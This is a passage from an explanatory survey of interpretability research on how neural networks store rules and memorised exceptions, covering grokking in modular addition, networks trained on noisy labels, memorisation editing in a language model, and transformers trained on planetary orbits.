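| Change to the network | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the activity of the 433 neurons with the fitted formulas | 3% higher |
| Keep only the parts of the neurons' activity that depend on a + b at the five frequencies | 77% lower |
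| Keep only the five frequencies in the final scores | 70% lower |
| Remove the ten output waves from the neurons' activity | Rises to 5.27, worse than guessing |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. This is much stronger evidence than matching answers alone.

As with the promoter rules, however, the description is simpler than the network. Removing everything outside the description lowers the loss, so the weights must also contain leftovers that slightly interfere. These leftovers can be large. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) reports a similar transformer in which the main frequencies explained at most about 54% of the variation in the neurons' activity, yet keeping only the top five frequencies in its scores still preserved 99.98% accuracy.

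### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they used two losses to measure how much the network relied on them at each point in training. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the scores, and it falls as the general rule improves. The excluded loss is the loss when only those five are removed. The researchers computed it on the training examples, where it stays low as long as the network can rely on memory.

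They found three phases, which they timed in epochs (passes through the training data):

1. *Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400.* The network fits its training examples without using the five frequencies.
2. *Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.* The restricted loss starts to fall and the excluded loss rises, so the network is moving from memory to the rule. Accuracy on new questions hardly changes.
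3. *Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.* The memorised material disappears, and accuracy on new questions jumps.

So the sudden jump comes after most of the rule is in place. Before the jump, the memorised answers obscured the rule's effect. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Weight decay favours the rule because it solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does.

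Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some similar pressure, but other networks have. Power and colleagues used none in their division run, and Gromov (2023) used none in the simplest version in *Grokking modular arithmetic*. Weight decay therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it usually speeds grokking up. The two measures also have a practical limit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of the field, explains that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and apply them to earlier stages afterwards. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

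### A formula for the weights

Gromov went a step further and wrote down weights that solve the task without any training. His network has one layer of N hidden neurons, and each neuron squares its input instead of applying a ReLU. The weights of neuron k are:

- from the first number, n₁: cos(2πkn₁/p + φₖ⁽¹⁾)
- from the second number, n₂: cos(2πkn₂/p + φₖ⁽²⁾)
- to the candidate answer q: cos(−2πkq/p − φₖ⁽³⁾)

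Here p is the modulus, and k is both the neuron's number and its frequency. The three φ's are phases, which shift each wave sideways. They are random, except that for each neuron the two input phases must add up to the output phase: φₖ⁽¹⁾ + φₖ⁽²⁾ = φₖ⁽³⁾.

This works because each neuron adds two cosines, one for each input number, and squares the sum. The square includes the product of the cosines, which contains a wave in the sum of their angles and therefore in n₁ + n₂. Multiplying this wave by the output weight gives the term cos(2πk(n₁ + n₂ − q)/p), the same score as in the worked sum, because the condition on the phases removes every shift from it. The square also produces several unwanted waves, but these keep their random shifts, so they largely cancel across many neurons.

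A single neuron therefore can't carry out the rule, even at one frequency, because nothing would cancel its unwanted waves. Extra neurons repeat the same frequencies with different phases, which improves the cancellation.

Gromov found that training arrives at nearly the same solution, with phases that come close to satisfying his condition. To reach perfect accuracy, the trained networks needed fewer neurons than his formula, since training can adjust the phases together instead of choosing them at random. But their weights were noisier than the formula's.

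In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this description fits a network of 512 ReLU neurons trained on addition modulo 23. Each neuron had 23 input weights, shared by both numbers, and 23 output weights, which makes 23,552 weights in total. Each neuron settled on a single frequency. Its output phase was twice its input phase, as Gromov's condition requires when both numbers use the same weights. The waves also had nearly the same height in every neuron. So about 1,000 numbers, a frequency and a phase for each neuron, can replace most of the 23,552 weights.

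A wide network can be described even more briefly, because its neurons cover all 11 frequencies and the phases at each frequency are spread evenly round the circle. Assuming a perfectly even spread and neurons that square their input, He and colleagues worked out the network's output exactly. It has a peak at the right answer and two false peaks, half as high, at twice each input. For 3 + 4 modulo 23, the output would be highest at 7, with smaller peaks at 6 and 8.

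The description also explains why the trained network works with some nonlinear functions and not others. After training, He and colleagues replaced the ReLU with other functions. With the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, the network still got everything right. With the cube, or no nonlinear function at all, accuracy fell to about 4%, which is no better than guessing. The evenly spread phases cancel the part of each neuron's output that changes sign with its input, so a usable output remains only if the function has a symmetric part.

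It is less settled why training finds waves. According to He and colleagues, each neuron starts as a random mixture of all frequencies, which then compete. The winning frequency tends to be one that starts out large and whose input and output phases already nearly match. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects to theories that start by breaking the weights into frequencies, because doing so assumes that frequencies are relevant. It aims to derive the waves from the training data instead.

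### How many neurons the rule occupies

He and colleagues trained their main network on all 529 possible questions with correct answers, so missing or faulty data can't explain why the rule occupied all 512 neurons. A shortage of neurons can't explain it either, since much smaller networks can learn the task.

In van Gelder's terms, the storage is more extended than superposed. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, 44 neurons carried frequency 14, and other groups carried the other frequencies, with little overlap. Removing one frequency would therefore do little damage to the rest. But no single group of neurons holds the answer to any particular question, because every answer depends on all five frequencies.

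The number of neurons a network uses depends heavily on how it is trained. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer on addition modulo 31. They measured an "effective" number of neurons, which is 256 if all have equally strong outgoing weights and lower if some dominate. Under standard training, the effective number was about 154, and about 84 neurons were almost unused. When they rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received an equally strong training signal, the effective number rose to 254. The networks still used the same frequency-based procedure, but accuracy on new questions fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

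Sager and colleagues trace the difference to weight decay, which shrinks all neurons. Those with a weak training signal don't grow enough to offset the shrinking. The standard networks used nearly all their neurons when they had just fitted the training examples, and around 60% by the time of grokking. This drop partly supports the argument that grokking makes rules compact, but the number leveled off at 154 neurons, even with more training.

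The rule needs far fewer neurons. Sager and colleagues started with layers of 2,048 neurons and deleted neurons one at a time for as long as accuracy stayed above 95%. Standard training left between 33 and 98 neurons, equal training signals left between 138 and 229, and a third training method left only 14 to 22. The need for cancellation explains part of why the rule is spread across so many neurons, but the training method and the spare neurons available explain most of it.

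All these networks can be described briefly, but only in terms of frequencies. A single neuron's weights, listed in order, go up and down 14 or 35 times, and someone reading them one by one would see little sign of addition. After a Fourier transform, nearly all the coefficients are close to zero. How close depends on the network's design. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five frequencies held 98.5% of the embedding's energy (the sum of its squared values) in a transformer, but only about 75% in networks without attention.

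Including the definition of these units makes the description only slightly longer, because the Fourier transform is a standard formula with no parameters fitted to the network.

Still, someone has to know which units to try, and multiplication shows how easy the right ones are to miss. Power and colleagues point out that multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime p is the same task as adding modulo p − 1, with the symbols renamed. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, starting from 2⁰. Multiplying 2 by 4 means adding their exponents, 1 and 2, to get 2³, which is 3 modulo 5. If a network learned this task with waves, its weights would look irregular with the numbers in their usual order, and we would see the waves only after sorting the numbers as 1, 2, 4, 3.

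### Clocks and pizzas

Even for this rule, networks may not all use the same procedure. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to give the two numbers equal weight.

The network with ordinary attention added angles, as described above, a procedure Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It requires multiplying one input by the other, which attention can do. The network with fixed attention used a different procedure, the Pizza, which finds the point halfway between the two numbers' positions on the circle and computes the answer from it.

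This is possible because all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. Modulo 5, the pairs (1, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 2) all add up to 2. Their midpoints lie on the line at 72 degrees, although the one for (3, 4) is on the opposite side of the centre from the other two. The network has to find the line and ignore the side. This takes only an absolute value, which ReLU neurons can easily compute.

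The Pizza's drawback is that midpoints near the centre are hard to tell apart. Its score is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, the midpoint's distance from the centre. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for all three pairs above. The Pizza gives it 1 for (1, 1), 0.809 for (3, 4) and 0.309 for (0, 2).

Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with fixed attention. When they kept only one circle of its embedding, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%. The network answered 32.8% of questions correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three, because pairs that are far apart on one circle can be close together on another. The network with ordinary attention answered all questions correctly with three circles.

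They then varied the strength of attention between these extremes. Weak attention led to the Pizza and strong attention to the Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks seemed to mix the two, and many fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. In others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain.

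### One procedure or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these differences are smaller than they look. They compare all these networks to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For instance, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. A prime modulus has no such exact divisions, but a neuron with one frequency does something similar by being active for a group of sums that lie close together on its circle. Each frequency groups the sums differently, and only the right answer is in all the active groups.

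McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks followed this pattern. They also resolved a discrepancy between earlier results, in which networks like Gromov's use every available frequency while the transformers use a handful. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer was enough to switch a network from using every frequency to using a handful, although McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

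In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenged the division into Clocks and Pizzas. They took one trained model of each kind, both published by Zhong and colleagues, and examined the inputs to groups of neurons that shared a frequency. In both models, these inputs formed the flat disc that adding two points on a circle produces, as in the Pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same similarity. They concluded that the pure Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. A network that received the two numbers side by side instead kept their angles separate, which gives a doughnut shape. The disc is a flattened version of this doughnut.

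The frequencies also appear in networks designed very differently from these. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found four of them in a network that receives pictures of two numbers and generates a picture of their sum. This result doesn't establish whether language models add in a similar way.

We can count all this as one procedure or as several, depending on how much detail we want. The shared account covers more networks, but the two published kinds, the Clock and the Pizza, still had different outputs. The Pizza's scores depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers, while the Clock's depended on it much less. We need that detail to predict which questions a damaged network will get wrong.

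Even the most detailed formula omits some of what the neurons do. In *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026) studied the transformer released by Nanda and colleagues, which answers all 12,769 questions correctly. They nudged its inputs to positions between those of actual numbers and traced the effect through the neurons one frequency at a time. If the neurons added angles exactly as the ideal formula does, a small circle of nudges would come out as a circle. It typically came out as an ellipse about 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as it was wide, and at some points it was also mirrored. The amount of distortion was almost unrelated to the right answer's lead over the alternatives. Because the inputs are rows of the embedding, nudging them amounts to changing weights. The formula would therefore mispredict the effect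 of some small weight edits, even though it gives the right answer to every question.

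## Modular addition with wrong labels or too few examples

Most of the networks in the previous section had enough examples to learn addition, and all the answers they trained on were correct. This section covers networks trained on too few examples or on some wrong answers. Modular addition is good for testing both because researchers know what the rule looks like in the weights and can see what poor data does to it.

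### Why more examples favour the rule

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues start from the idea that a network can answer its training questions with either of two circuits, one that memorises and one that follows the rule. They call a circuit efficient if it gives the right answer a high score with small weights.

Efficiency matters because raising the right answer's score lowers the ordinary loss but takes larger weights, while weight decay shrinks them. If the rule's circuit is more efficient, training can reduce the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit. Grokking also requires the network to learn the rule more slowly than it memorises the examples, or there would be no delay. Varma and colleagues checked this with a simulation in which two fixed lookup tables stood in for the circuits and training adjusted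 only how strongly each one counted. The simulation reproduced grokking. When they made the rule's table less efficient, the error on new questions never fell, and when both tables were equally quick to learn, the delay disappeared.

The amount of data matters because a memorising circuit has to store every new example, while a general one already gets it right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule needs weights of total size 20 however many examples there are, and that memorising needs 0.01 per example. Memorising then needs 10 for 1,000 examples, which is less than the rule needs, and 50 for 5,000, which is more. The two are equal at 2,000 examples, which would be the *critical dataset size*. The strength of weight decay should not move this point, because it scales the penalty on both circuits in the same proportion.

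Varma and colleagues tested the first step of the argument by training one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. Some received completely random answers, so they could only memorise. Others received so much correct data that the general rule's waves accounted for over 95% of the size of their output scores. The memorising networks needed larger weights to reach a given score as the dataset grew, but the others did not. The size of the weights needed varied a lot with the random starting weights, and a few memorising networks needed smaller weights than the networks using the general rule.

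### Losing a rule the network had already learned

If this argument is right, a network that has learned the rule should lose it when trained further on fewer examples than the critical number, because memorising is then more efficient. Varma and colleagues call this *ungrokking*.

Researchers first trained networks on all 12,769 possible sums, which gave perfect accuracy, and then continued training them on subsets of about 390 to 1,500 of those sums. With the smallest subsets, accuracy on the omitted sums collapsed, while accuracy on the subset stayed perfect. The change was sharp as subset size varied, and the strength of weight decay had almost no effect on the size at which it occurred. The same thing happened on many other small mathematical tasks. The second stage used only correct sums that the networks had already seen, so reducing the amount of data alone was enough to change what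 they stored.

Near the critical size, neither circuit has a clear advantage, and a network might end up with a mixture of the two. It would then show *semi-grokking*, a late rise to middling accuracy. Semi-grokking was much harder to produce. Of 200 networks trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, at least six clearly showed it at the end of training, and one of them levelled off at 83% accuracy. Others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they learned the rule completely.

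The critical size is less definite than we would expect from the argument, because it depends on the network's history as well as on how efficient each circuit is. Networks that started from random weights needed about 2,000 sums to reach 70% accuracy on new ones, while networks that already had the rule kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. For networks that grok without weight decay, Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to weight decay's, but weaker.

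Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found a more gradual threshold in text. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, they trained one-layer transformers to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, with starting weights ten times the normal size to induce grokking. Accuracy on new reviews rose gradually from about 67% with little data to about 80% with more. Larger models needed more data. On a bigger collection of Yelp reviews, training on a tenth of the data lowered performance by only about 5%. Many reviews can be judged correctly from only some of the clues, unlike modular addition, where half of the rule is of little use.

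In these experiments, when the network had too little data, the rule disappeared or existed alongside memorised answers rather than becoming more scattered. Varma and colleagues could not say how the memorised answers were arranged in the weights, because nobody had worked out the memorising procedure.

### When a third of the answers are wrong

Researchers have been able to see the arrangement in networks trained with some wrong answers. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) used a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons that square their input, as in Gromov's formula. With a modulus of 97, there are 9,409 possible sums. They trained on half of them and replaced 35% of the training answers with random numbers. The training set therefore contained about 3,060 correct sums and 1,650 wrong ones, with no labels to distinguish them.

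It learned both. Its accuracy on new sums was close to 100%, and it also reproduced nearly all the wrong answers it had trained on. Doshi and colleagues call this outcome coexistence. They then varied the amount of data, the share of wrong answers and the strength of regularisation, a general name for changes to training that discourage a network from fitting every detail of its examples. They found six outcomes:

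| Outcome | Correct on new sums? | Reproduces the wrong answers? | When it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Yes | Yes | No regularisation |
| Partial inversion | Yes | Some | Moderate weight decay |
| Full inversion | Yes | No | Strong weight decay |
| Memorisation | No | Yes | Very little data or very many wrong answers |
| Forgetting | No | No | Extreme weight decay |
| Confusion | No | Not all | Extreme dropout |

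"Inversion" means that the network does better on new sums than on its training examples. In full inversion, training accuracy stops at about 65%, because the network gives the correct sum for the other 35%, whose labels are wrong. With plenty of data, some networks corrected some of the wrong labels even without regularisation. Unlike the other failures, forgetting happened because weight decay kept shrinking the network's weights after it had learned the rule, until nothing useful remained.

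### Telling the neurons apart

To find the neurons that carried the rule, Doshi and colleagues measured how wave-like each neuron's weights were. They used the *inverse participation ratio*, or IPR, which physicists use to measure how concentrated something is. A Fourier transform splits a neuron's 97 weights from one of the input numbers into 97 wave components with strengths c₁ to c₉₇. The ratio is then

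IPR = (c₁⁴ + c₂⁴ + … + c₉₇⁴) / (c₁² + c₂² + … + c₉₇²)²

If one component has strength c and the rest are zero, the score is c⁴/(c²)² = 1. If all 97 have the same strength, it is 97c⁴/(97c²)² = 1/97, or about 0.01. If two are equal and the rest are zero, it is ½. A pure wave can also score as low as ½ if we count its sine and cosine parts as separate components. Each neuron's final score is the average over its three lists of weights: from the first number, from the second, and to the possible answers.

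In the coexistence network, the scores fell into two separate groups, one for strongly wave-like neurons and one for the rest. Doshi and colleagues then tested what each group did by removing neurons one at a time.

Removing the least wave-like neurons first made the network gradually stop reproducing the wrong answers, while its accuracy on new sums and on the correct training examples stayed high. Removing the most wave-like neurons first lowered its accuracy on new sums, but it kept reproducing the wrong answers. Removing many neurons from either group therefore did little harm to the other group's task, which is much better evidence of separate storage than removing neurons in only one order would have been.

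The result was even clearer in a partial-inversion network, where removing the wave-like neurons made the network reproduce more of the wrong answers. The network had stored these answers, but the rule had outweighed them. Consistent with this, the output scores for a mislabelled sum had two peaks, one at the correct answer and one at the wrong label, and the higher peak determined the network's answer.

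The network stored the wrong answers as exceptions, using neurons that could otherwise have carried waves, and kept the rule in its usual form. The rule was still spread across the wave-like neurons, which compute the answer together, but there is no sign that the wrong answers made it spread further.

Doshi and colleagues found that with little or no weight decay, the less wave-like neurons, which memorise the exceptions, also helped to cancel unwanted waves produced by the rule's neurons. Removing the memorising neurons barely affected which answer scored highest, but it did change the loss. A description that assigns these neurons only to the exceptions would therefore predict the network's answers well and its exact scores less well.

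### Three ways to suppress the exceptions

Weight decay, dropout and BatchNorm can all stop this network from reproducing the wrong answers, but they leave different things in the weights.

*Weight decay* increased the share of wave-like neurons, and in full inversion the memorising neurons almost disappeared. Weight decay also let the network learn the rule from less data, as we would expect from the efficiency argument.

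*Dropout* switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step. This does little harm to the rule, because modulus 97 allows only about 48 frequencies, so many of the 500 neurons can be redundant. It does more harm to memorised answers, which lack this redundancy. With dropout, too, nearly all neurons ended up wave-like.

*BatchNorm* (batch normalisation) rescales each neuron's output to a standard range, then multiplies it by a factor learned in training. With BatchNorm, the memorising neurons survived even when the network no longer reproduced any wrong answers. Training had given them small factors and the wave-like neurons large ones. A network trained with weight decay has almost no memorising neurons, but testing only the answers would not distinguish the two networks.

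These differences depend on the design of the network. In one-layer transformers and three-layer ReLU networks, only weight decay led to full inversion. Dropout mostly caused confusion, and BatchNorm led at most to coexistence. Doshi and colleagues also trained a four-layer network on handwritten digits. Weight decay again removed the effect of wrong labels, and dropout lowered accuracy on both training and test examples. They could not look for separate groups of neurons in this network, because no one knows what the general rule for recognising digits looks like in the weights.

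### When the rule and the exceptions share neurons

The neat separation into two groups does not always hold, even for modular addition. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer ReLU networks on half of the sums modulo 113, with up to 80% of the answers deliberately wrong. At 80%, only about 1,280 of the 6,384 training answers were correct. The networks fitted the wrong answers and appeared not to have learned the rule.

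Liu and Lu then filtered each neuron's input and output weights, keeping only the frequency that was strongest in the output weights. The filtered network was almost perfect on new sums, so the original weights already contained the rule, even though four out of five training answers were wrong. The phases of the filtered waves also satisfied Gromov's condition. A network built from the removed parts still reproduced many of the wrong answers but had almost no ability to add.

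Removing whole neurons improved accuracy on new sums by far less than filtering did. Liu and Lu ranked the neurons by their IPR and, separately, by how strongly each could influence the output, then kept the best-scoring ones. Filtering the selected neurons afterwards did not close the gap in accuracy, so some of the rule must have been in the neurons they discarded. A single neuron could carry both a wave for the rule and irregular weights for the exceptions.

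The rule and the exceptions therefore overlap in the neurons but can be separated by frequency. This supports the idea that a rule can look tangled because of the units used to describe it. But the filter works only if one already knows the rule consists of waves. It also doesn't split the network exactly in two, since the ReLU acts on both parts together and the outputs of the two filtered networks don't add up to the original output.

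On another addition task, the memorized exceptions depended on the rule. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 ordinary sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong answers. By step 4,000, the network had learned the rule well enough to give the correct first digit for nearly all of the mislabelled sums. It began to reproduce the wrong answers only after step 5,000.

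The network still computed the correct answers to the mislabelled sums. Du and colleagues read off the answer it would have given if it had stopped one layer early. For these sums, the first digit was correct about half the time and matched the wrong label only about a tenth of the time. The final layer then changed the answer to the wrong label in almost every case.

In one example, the network had memorised 3536 + 4028 = 6108, although the correct sum is 7564. The neuron that mattered most was normally active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. When the network memorised the wrong answer, this neuron's activity for the question fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while the general pattern of activity became noisier but otherwise changed little. When Du and colleagues restored the later layers' neurons to their activity from before memorisation, most of the wrong answers disappeared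 and accuracy on new sums returned to 100%.

So the network stored this exception as a small distortion in a neuron that also served the rule. A second task confirmed that memorised exceptions depend on the rule's computation. It used questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?", again with some wrong answers. To follow the rule, the network first has to identify the mentor. It could have memorised the wrong answers without this step, but deleting the information about the mentor also made it worse at reproducing them.

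### Mislabelled pictures

Nobody has a formula like Gromov's for larger networks that classify pictures, but researchers can still investigate which parts of these networks the mislabelled examples depend on. Several earlier studies had concluded that the last few layers memorise and the earlier ones generalise. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) tested this on standard picture classifiers trained with wrong labels on 10% of the pictures.

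The researchers reset one layer at a time to its random starting weights, froze the others and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled pictures only. For most layers, including the last ones, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled pictures their wrong labels, although the retraining had not included those pictures. The other layers must therefore have held enough information to restore the wrong labels, so none of these layers was the only place where that information was stored.

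Maini and colleagues next counted how many units they had to switch off to change the network's answer for a picture. (In most layers, a unit was a channel, a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the picture.) On average, they had to switch off 5.1 units for a mislabelled picture and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Switching off the units for a mislabelled picture also reduced the network's accuracy on other pictures less than switching off those for a correctly labelled one. For both kinds of picture, the units came from several layers, mostly the same ones.

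They concluded that a small number of scattered neurons memorise the wrong labels. But that number may be too low. A mislabelled picture of a cat still looks like a cat, so the rest of the network may already be pushing towards the correct answer, as it did in the sums with two peaks. Switching off five units could then be enough to change the output to the correct answer, even if many other units also stored part of the exception.

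Maini and colleagues also showed that a designer can choose where the exceptions go. In their version of dropout, some units in each layer are always active, and each training picture has a few additional units that are active only when that picture comes up. After training, they switched off the additional units. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the share of wrong labels that the network reproduced fell from 99.3% to 3.1%, and accuracy on new pictures rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training pictures fell from 99.9% to 90.8%. Most of the pictures behind this drop were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled in the original collection. With ordinary dropout, the network still reproduced 99.5% of the wrong labels. The data were the same in both cases, so whether the exceptions could be removed cleanly depended on the training method.

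### Shared and rarely used directions in language models

Language models are expensive to retrain, so a method that works on a network that is already trained would be more useful for them. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) propose one in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Their method looks for directions in the weights. A direction is a particular combination of changes to many weights.

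The method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move along a direction. For a single memorised example, some directions are very steep, because a small change is enough to destroy the memory. These directions differ between examples, so each looks nearly flat when curvature is averaged over many examples, while directions that many inputs use stay steep. Merullo and colleagues therefore estimated the average curvature, kept the steepest directions in a few layers and deleted the flattest.

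They first tried this on a picture classifier trained with 10% wrong labels:

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled training pictures given their wrong label | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| Mislabelled training pictures given their true label | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on new pictures | 67.0% | 71.7% |

As in the addition networks, a general ability was already present before the edit, but the exceptions masked it. The edit did not recover all the accuracy lost to wrong labels, since a network trained without them reached 77.2% on new pictures.

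Merullo and colleagues then edited three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training text is public. They tested it on passages it had memorised word for word. Before the edit, it completed 99.9% of them exactly, and afterwards 3.4%. For a separate set of famous quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method that had trained on examples of memorised text did about as well on the passages but still left 60% of the quotations intact. The edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and its effect on other abilities varied widely:

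| Task | Share of original performance that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text provided | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Memorised text is a different kind of exception from a wrong label, because it is usually copied correctly from the training data. Arithmetic's position near the bottom is also surprising, since addition is as clear a rule as any. In one word problem, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

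Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised many of its sums, or it may have a precise method for arithmetic that relies on directions few other tasks use. Their results don't show which is correct. In the second case, the edit would have removed part of a real rule because the rule seldom comes up. Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature of OLMo-2 over about 20 million tokens of its general training mixture, and in that average a direction that only arithmetic needs can look as flat as one that stores a single quotation. In a modular addition network, by contrast, every example requires addition, so all the examples share the rule.

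## Planetary orbits and pictures: clean data without a compact rule

Simulated planetary orbits all follow the same rule, as do examples of modular addition, and researchers can generate as many correct examples of either as they like. Pictures of symmetric objects are similar, because one half nearly determines the other. Networks have learned to reproduce both orbits and pictures almost perfectly, but researchers who looked for the short rule behind the data often found only traces of it.

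### Predicting orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse. It recorded positions weekly in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. To turn positions into tokens, the researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins about 2 million kilometres wide.

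The transformer had 109 million parameters and learned to predict each position from the earlier ones. Its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in positions in solar systems it had not trained on. Compared with assuming that the planet stays where it is, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

A network could predict where a planet will go without computing gravity. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus, which is enough to make that prediction. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to other problems. Under this law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

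Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformer had learned Newton's law by fine-tuning it, or training it further, to output the force on a planet at each point of an orbit. A network that already used masses and distances should need few examples to learn this task. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, and the network predicted the force at the other points poorly.

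A broader test gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of the network, each on a different simple function of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The copies often gave different answers for planets in very similar states, and similar answers for planets in very different states.

### Reading a network with symbolic regression

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The program builds candidate formulas from a list of allowed operations, then keeps changing the ones that fit best, favoring short ones. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on about 10,000 simulated systems to predict only the strength of the force, then used symbolic regression on its predictions. The program could combine the true masses and distance using addition, multiplication, inverses, sines, cosines and exponentials. Newton's law easily fits within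 the length limit they set.

They repeated the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions. In these formulas, m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ the star's:

| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of them resembles Newton's law. Planet masses in the simulation were at most 0.001, so the second formula gives practically the same force for every planet at every distance.

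All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, which gives one fixed output for each input. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. A more cautious reading is that no short formula fits the network's outputs, so the search returns whichever odd formula happens to fit each sample.

As a check, the researchers replaced the network with a program that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted each force from the two most similar cases it had stored. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from these predictions all five times, so the search can find the law when the predictions are good enough. But the program itself contains no formula, so a formula found this way describes only a program's answers, as a TREPAN tree does.

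### Whether the test damaged the network

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it may destroy the very thing the researchers are looking for. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment to check this. They left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe, which predicts the force as a weighted sum of the network's activations. They then compared the probe with fine-tuning on 50 sets of orbits from outside the range of the training data:

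| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

After full fine-tuning, the deeper layers carried less information about a planet's speed and its distance from the star. The original network therefore contained much more information about the force than the fine-tuning test suggested.

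It is less clear why fine-tuning removed this information. Internò and colleagues attribute the loss to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. But the force depends just as much on distance when the star's mass is fixed, so this is a strange reason for a network to lose information about distance. It also doesn't obviously explain the larger experiment by Vafa and colleagues, who report drawing star masses from the same wide range as in the original training.

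The unchanged network didn't hold a precise version of Newton's law either. The probe's predictions were off by about 25% on average. Symbolic regression on those predictions produced a formula that adds a 1/r² term to an extra expression in r and m₂, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the masses.

As with any probe, this result doesn't show that the network uses the force to predict positions. A better test would remove the force signal from the activations and check whether the predicted orbits change.

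### Kepler's rule or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the network's design. One problem was that each of the 7,000 bins starts with a random list of numbers as its embedding, so nothing in the input shows that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. The transformer trained by Vafa and colleagues had learned the bins' order only roughly. A linear probe on its embeddings recovered the bins' positions with an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. That is enough to distinguish distant parts of the solar system, but neighbouring positions were badly mixed up. Later layers could still work out distances in some more complicated way, but they had to start from these imprecise positions.

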